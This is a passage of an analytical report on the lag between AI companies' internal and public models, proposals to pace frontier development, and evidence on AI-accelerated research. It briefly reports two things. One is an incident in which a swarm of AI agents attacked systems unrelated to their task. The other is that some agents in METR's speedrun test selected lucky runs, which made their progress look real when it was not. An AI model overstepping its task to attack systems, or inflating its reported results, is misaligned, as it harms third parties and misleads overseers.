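| OpenAI's safety work and other changes before it released GPT-4 | 2022–23 | At least 6 months |
| Anthropic's account of when it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| METR's tests of internal models at four companies | February to May 2026 | Up to about 3 months |

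The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wide because two versions had that name. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version about seven months before his statement and the other about three months before it. The lag between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the older version, or six to nine if he meant the newer one.

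The most recent and most direct evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March. According to an online summary, METR found that none of these was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May. Publicly documented models had therefore caught up within two to three months. But companies can document a model before most customers can buy it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the lag for ordinary customers may have been longer.

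A usual lag of two to six months fits all three cases reasonably well. None of these cases covers the models Mills described, and there is no good public estimate of the lag for late 2026.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag stays the same. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, so a four-month lag leaves customers 4.7 points behind. If progress inside the companies became twice as fast, employees could see a gap of 9.3 points with the same four-month lag.

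### How smooth progress becomes uneven

If a firm holds each model back for the same length of time, customers get improvements later but at the same rate. For example, a firm's best internal model might start at 100 points and improve by one point a month. If the firm releases a three-month-old model every three months, customers are always behind, but they still gain three points each quarter.

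Now suppose the firm skips its releases in months 12 and 15 because it is worried about safety. The last column of the table adds a rival that is two months behind the firm internally and keeps releasing on the normal schedule.

| Month | Best internal model | On sale, normal schedule | On sale, two releases skipped | Best on sale, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 106 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
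| 9 | 109 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 12 | 112 | 109 | 106 | 107 |
| 15 | 115 | 112 | 106 | 110 |
| 18 | 118 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 21 | 121 | 118 | 118 | 118 |

Without the rival, customers gain nothing between months 9 and 18 and then gain nine points at once. Someone who saw only the products would think the firm had stalled and then made a breakthrough, although its internal model improved by the same amount every month. With the rival, customers gain one point, then three, then five. Progress is still a little uneven, but the rival's releases fill most of the gap.

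The rival can do this only if it keeps selling. If the same danger or government order stops both firms, customers get the nine-point jump after all. Competition is therefore good protection against one cautious firm but does little against a problem that affects the whole industry.

Faster research would make the jumps between releases larger even on the normal schedule. If the internal model improved by two points a month, each quarterly release would improve on the last by six points instead of three. To keep the jumps at three points, the firm would have to release a model every six weeks, which would leave less time to test each one.

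### Do firms keep finished models in reserve?

One speculation is that firms keep finished models ready and launch them when a rival launches one, to draw customers' attention away from the rival's model. This is consistent with Taboga's account that American developers quickly responded with product releases after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Nobody can train a frontier model in a few days, so any released that soon must have been nearly ready. It is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's typical frontier release came one week after a rival's.

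But releases are now so frequent that chance could produce the same pattern. Segreto counted one new frontier model every 8 days in 2026. If firms released models at that rate but at random times, any launch would have an 83% chance of being followed by another within two weeks. Half of all releases would come within six days of the previous one.

A firm that holds back a finished model also loses market share, since a frontier version launched four weeks late on OpenRouter would start with about a fifth less. Safety testing and a shortage of chips can explain long delays even if the firm has no plan to surprise a rival, and Mills's sources described safety as the obstacle.

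A firm can easily move a launch by a few days to answer a competitor, and some probably do. There is no direct evidence that any firm holds back finished models for months for the same reason. Knowing when firms finished training and testing their models would help settle the question, but they rarely publish those dates.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Some AI executives now want the whole industry to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One main reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

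Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

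Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. For example, competitors that agree to delay their products could break competition law.

Evaluators don't change a release date by themselves, but they may make it easier for firms to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh show why with their model of two firms. The fastest possible pace of development is 1, and safety research advances at a slower pace, *g*. The firms are pacing if they also develop at *g*, so that their deployed models never get ahead of safety. Because each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, after a lag *L*, a firm that secretly develops at full speed builds up a lead of

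*L*(1 − *g*)

before its rival can respond. If safety research moves half as fast as development can, a six-month lag allows a lead of three months' work at full speed. A one-month lag allows a lead of about two weeks.

Whether the lead is worth the risk depends on λ, the rate at which disaster strikes while deployed models are ahead of safety. A firm's profit before any disaster is exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*), where *Aᵢ* is its own deployed capability and *Aⱼ* is its rival's. In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α at 2, β at 1, *g* at ½ and firms' discount rate on future profits at 3. With those values and a constant λ, their formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can last.

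| Disaster rate (λ) | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Firms that see little danger can trust each other only if they learn of each other's progress very quickly. Evaluators who reported on internal models would shorten the time in which a firm could race unnoticed, even if its release dates stayed the same. A shorter lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms may still race whatever the lag.

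The model assumes that AI poses no danger until a firm deploys it. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, so that assumption is already false. A firm that delays a release but keeps using the model internally removes only some of the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published in November, proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". At 14 ECI points a year,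 six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points.

When a firm delays releasing a model it has already trained, it has a model that its customers can't use. Delaying the training itself affects the firm and its customers equally, because neither has the model yet. Anthropic's delay comes before training, so it shouldn't widen the gap between the company's internal and public models, although it may leave both further behind those of its rivals.

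Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait restricts research, so a company could presumably still sell the model in the meantime. This would make keeping a new model internal less profitable, because the company would forgo sales during the wait without being able to use the model to develop its successor.

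Another proposal could have the opposite effect on customers. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. If a law blocked only deployment, companies could keep improving their internal models, and customers would get several steps of progress at once when the safety work was finished. If it also blocked training, public progress would still pause, but companies would accumulate far fewer unreleased improvements.

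## Does using AI to build AI end the steady pattern?

A firm that sells a coding model also employs programmers and researchers who use it every day, so an improvement that attracts customers can also speed up work on the model's successor. A better passenger aircraft, by contrast, does little to help its maker design the next one. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. But the industry's capability scores did not depart from their earlier trend in 2026, and it isn't clear that this feedback has become strong enough to keep making progress faster.

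### When does the loop keep speeding up?

If AI doubles the speed of research once, a firm that gained 14 ECI points a year will gain 28 a year from then on, which is faster but still steady. The yearly gain keeps growing only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note from July, discuss a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A simple example shows the condition. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its methods, so that the same computing achieves twice as much. Each further doubling takes *d* times as much research as the last, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Each doubling also improves the AI that helps with research,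 which multiplies the speed of research by *k*. The *n*th doubling then takes

12 × (*d*/*k*)ⁿ⁻¹ months

The table shows the results if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last.

| Doubling | *k* = 1.2 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 15 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3rd | 19 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 4th | 23 months | 12 months | 5 months |
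| 5th | 29 months | 12 months | 4 months |

Progress slows if *k* is less than *d*, continues at a steady pace if they are equal, and keeps accelerating if *k* is greater. In the last column, all future doublings together would take only 48 months, so something outside the example would have to stop the process before then.

The middle column would look like a straight line on the ECI. Without help from AI, *k* would be 1 and the doublings would take 12, 18 and 27 months. So even when the trend is straight, AI may be contributing to research and keeping the trend straight as ideas get harder to find.

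Research also needs computing power for experiments, which limits how much it speeds up when staff work faster. If AI multiplies what staff can do by *u*, overall progress might speed up by *u*ᵉ, where *e* is between 0 and 1. Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic informally polled its technical staff, and the 130 who answered said the model made them about four times as productive on average. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that reaching two would take roughly ten times as much productivity uplift. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt was less pessimistic and estimated that a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. These views imply that *e* is about 0.19 and 0.40, respectively.

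| Staff output multiplied by | Overall speed-up, from Anthropic's estimate | Overall speed-up, from Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 40 | 2 times | 4.4 times |

If every doubling in efficiency also doubled what staff could do, *k* would be 1.14 using Anthropic's figure and 1.32 using Greenblatt's. Both would be too low to keep up with the 1.5 in the example, though nobody knows the real value of *d*. Developers also keep buying more computing power, which can make up some of the difference.

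### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the estimation method, which relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If the 26% of the work that AI leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. But AI also helps with the work that people lead. In another of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

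Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company credited the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

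Both statements could be true. AI's contribution may have grown in the time between them, or it may have offset other things that were slowing research. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it included a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion about causes.

METR has tested more directly whether agents can replace researchers. It compares how much progress the same budget buys from people and from an agent working alone. The agent is better value up to a certain budget, called its expenditure horizon, and people are better value beyond that. If agents were better value at every budget, AI could take over that kind of research.

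The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave agents the record code from March 2026 and spent more than $10,000 on experiments and the agents' running costs. The agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. A person would be expected to improve the code by about 1.2% for $3,000.

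GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress because they had been selecting lucky runs, but when METR tested their final code again, it was no faster than the original. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, then stopped finding them sooner than people would have. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second agent would mostly find what the first one did. In most of the trials, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, which supports the view that faster thinking alone can't speed up research much.

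These agents worked without people, and a researcher who uses an agent may do better than either alone. Stronger models have also come out since. But speedrun contestants can't change the training text, and better text may be the larger source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as 12 times more computing would have, compared with 3.7 times for better model design and training methods. Their largest training runs used about a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations typically discussed for frontier models, so the ratio may be different for commercial systems.

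### The break in OpenAI's pretraining

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements that seemed to show a sudden acceleration. It had tested how well each of its base models, which have only been through pretraining, predicted code from OpenAI's own software that the model had not seen in training. It scored them by log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in the speedrun.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the test records the probability the model gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% contributes a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, while 90% contributes 0.11, so a lower loss means better predictions.

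*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss results for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

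GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. That number would fall by about 2% a year at the old pace and by 14% at the new one.

The size of the break is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and that Toby Ord worried the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the later models will look worse than they should unless OpenAI corrected for this. That would make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a sharp fall in February 2026. A developer can also lower a model's loss on code by adding more code to the training text, without improving the model as much at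 anything else.

Anthropic responded on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from the first Claude model to three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2 on capability (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

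METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

### Why capability scores did not bend too

Epoch AI's scores show almost no change in pace around the break. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, a rate of 14.7 points a year. It then rose at 15.1 points a year, reaching 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR's own Capability Index shows no break at that time either.

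Loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished product can do, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can add a lot of capability without changing the loss. The scores below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and use Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
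| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

This explains how capability can rise while loss stays flat, but not why the capability trend stayed the same when loss fell sharply in 2026. Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work something out. The ECI lets models write at length, so both abilities raise a model's score. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from the second ability before 2026 and more from the first since then.

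For example, a developer might gain 2 points from pretraining and 12 from longer reasoning one year, then 9 and 5 the next. Its loss would suddenly fall faster, but its total gain would be 14 points in both years. This fits the market argument quite well, because competing firms should switch to pretraining when reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to scale up. It would still be a coincidence if the two changes cancelled so exactly. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and dprkay raises another possibility, that scores like the ECI tend to form straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

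### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic saw a jump in its own models' capability scores. It fitted a straight line to the scores of eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which showed an improvement of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

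Anthropic's apparent speedup depended heavily on where the new trend began. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rose from 15.5 points to 28.8, or 1.86 times. If it changed at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, the gain rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The higher figure comes almost entirely from the difference between those two models, so it is a weak basis for predicting later gains.

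Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible said in interviews with the company that they had worked without significant help from the AI models available at the time. The company kept the details secret but gave outside reviewers more information. Mythos Preview was also much more expensive to use than the Opus models, which suggests that it was considerably larger.

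If AI had made all of Anthropic's research much faster by April, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, whereas a larger training run for Mythos Preview would not have affected it. Comparing the two models can't rule out later effects, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its staff could use Mythos Preview for long.

By October, METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and looking at internal data. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

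That difference matters to customers, who can buy from any developer. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI, so part of its faster progress may have come from the reasoning gain, which nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic got late. A company that is catching up can double its pace without making the best model on the market improve any faster. Once it leads, any further acceleration will also speed up improvement in the best model.

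### Three explanations

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, the part due to AI would be roughly 1.7 times, close to Greenblatt's estimate for a fourfold uplift. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

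The timing counts against this explanation for the first gains in 2026. A large training run takes an estimated three to four months, so the research behind a model released in February or March mostly dates from 2025. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February, and METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could still have helped with research that people led, and this explanation fits the gains of the summer and autumn better.

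Some Anthropic researchers gave other explanations. Of the 11 METR quoted, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, including one who called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Larger training runs alone are unlikely to explain OpenAI's break from the steady pattern. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose a tenfold increase lowered OpenAI's loss by 0.05. To keep the loss falling by 0.156 a year, each year's training run would have to use more than 1,000 times as much computing as the last.

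METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that company co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. His statement doesn't settle the question for Mythos Preview, because "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

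dprkay also thinks METR's finding may rule out a faster trend in computing without ruling out a single large step. If Mythos Preview's training computing was on trend, then Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were probably well below it. Claude models outside the Mythos family later improved even faster than those inside it, at 34.8 points a year. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was using Mythos to train them. On this account, a large model produced a jump and the smaller ones then caught up.

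After two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, gw argues, OpenAI caught up by using the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud in much the same way. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in the graph. OpenAI could then have combined the new methods with several increases in the size of its training runs.

The loss figures support this for the first few months. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's after almost three years, and that GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's. So by April 2026, the steep fall had only brought OpenAI back to the loss a larger model had reached 14 months earlier.

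By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had gone well past that level. METR's two slopes from February 2024 to November 2026 can be used to estimate how much catching up could explain. Over two slow years and then nine fast months, the loss falls by about 0.16, an average of 0.06 a year. That is less than half the recent pace but nearly three times the old one. If OpenAI has only been catching up, the fall should slow to about this average once the company has used the accumulated research. Anthropic's curve also fits gw's explanation, because a company whose pretraining never stalled should show a less obvious break. But catching up at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster as well.

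### What data would settle it?

The three explanations make different predictions for 2027.

| Main cause | Expected course of pretraining loss | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Keeps falling fast at several developers, even if training runs stop growing | Who or what found each new method, and when |
| Larger training runs | Falls in line with computing and slows when spending does | Computing used for each model |
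| OpenAI catching up | Slows at OpenAI but not elsewhere | When OpenAI first knew that each method worked |

Raschka has asked for OpenAI's graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the recent models lay on the same curve as the old ones, the increase in compute would explain the break. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

A developer could also train a small model for each quarter, using that quarter's methods and data and the same amount of computing each time. This would show how fast the methods and data had improved, but not why. To measure how much AI contributed, the developer could randomly assign some research projects to go without AI for a few months. METR's attempts to do this with programmers suggest that many researchers would refuse, and a company competing with other developers is unlikely to slow down its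 staff for long.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders may have trouble telling whether progress has accelerated, because companies have a commercial reason to withhold the evidence. Pachocki and McCandlish both acknowledged that publishing their figures would help competitors, and the data behind METR's conclusions about Anthropic remain mostly redacted.
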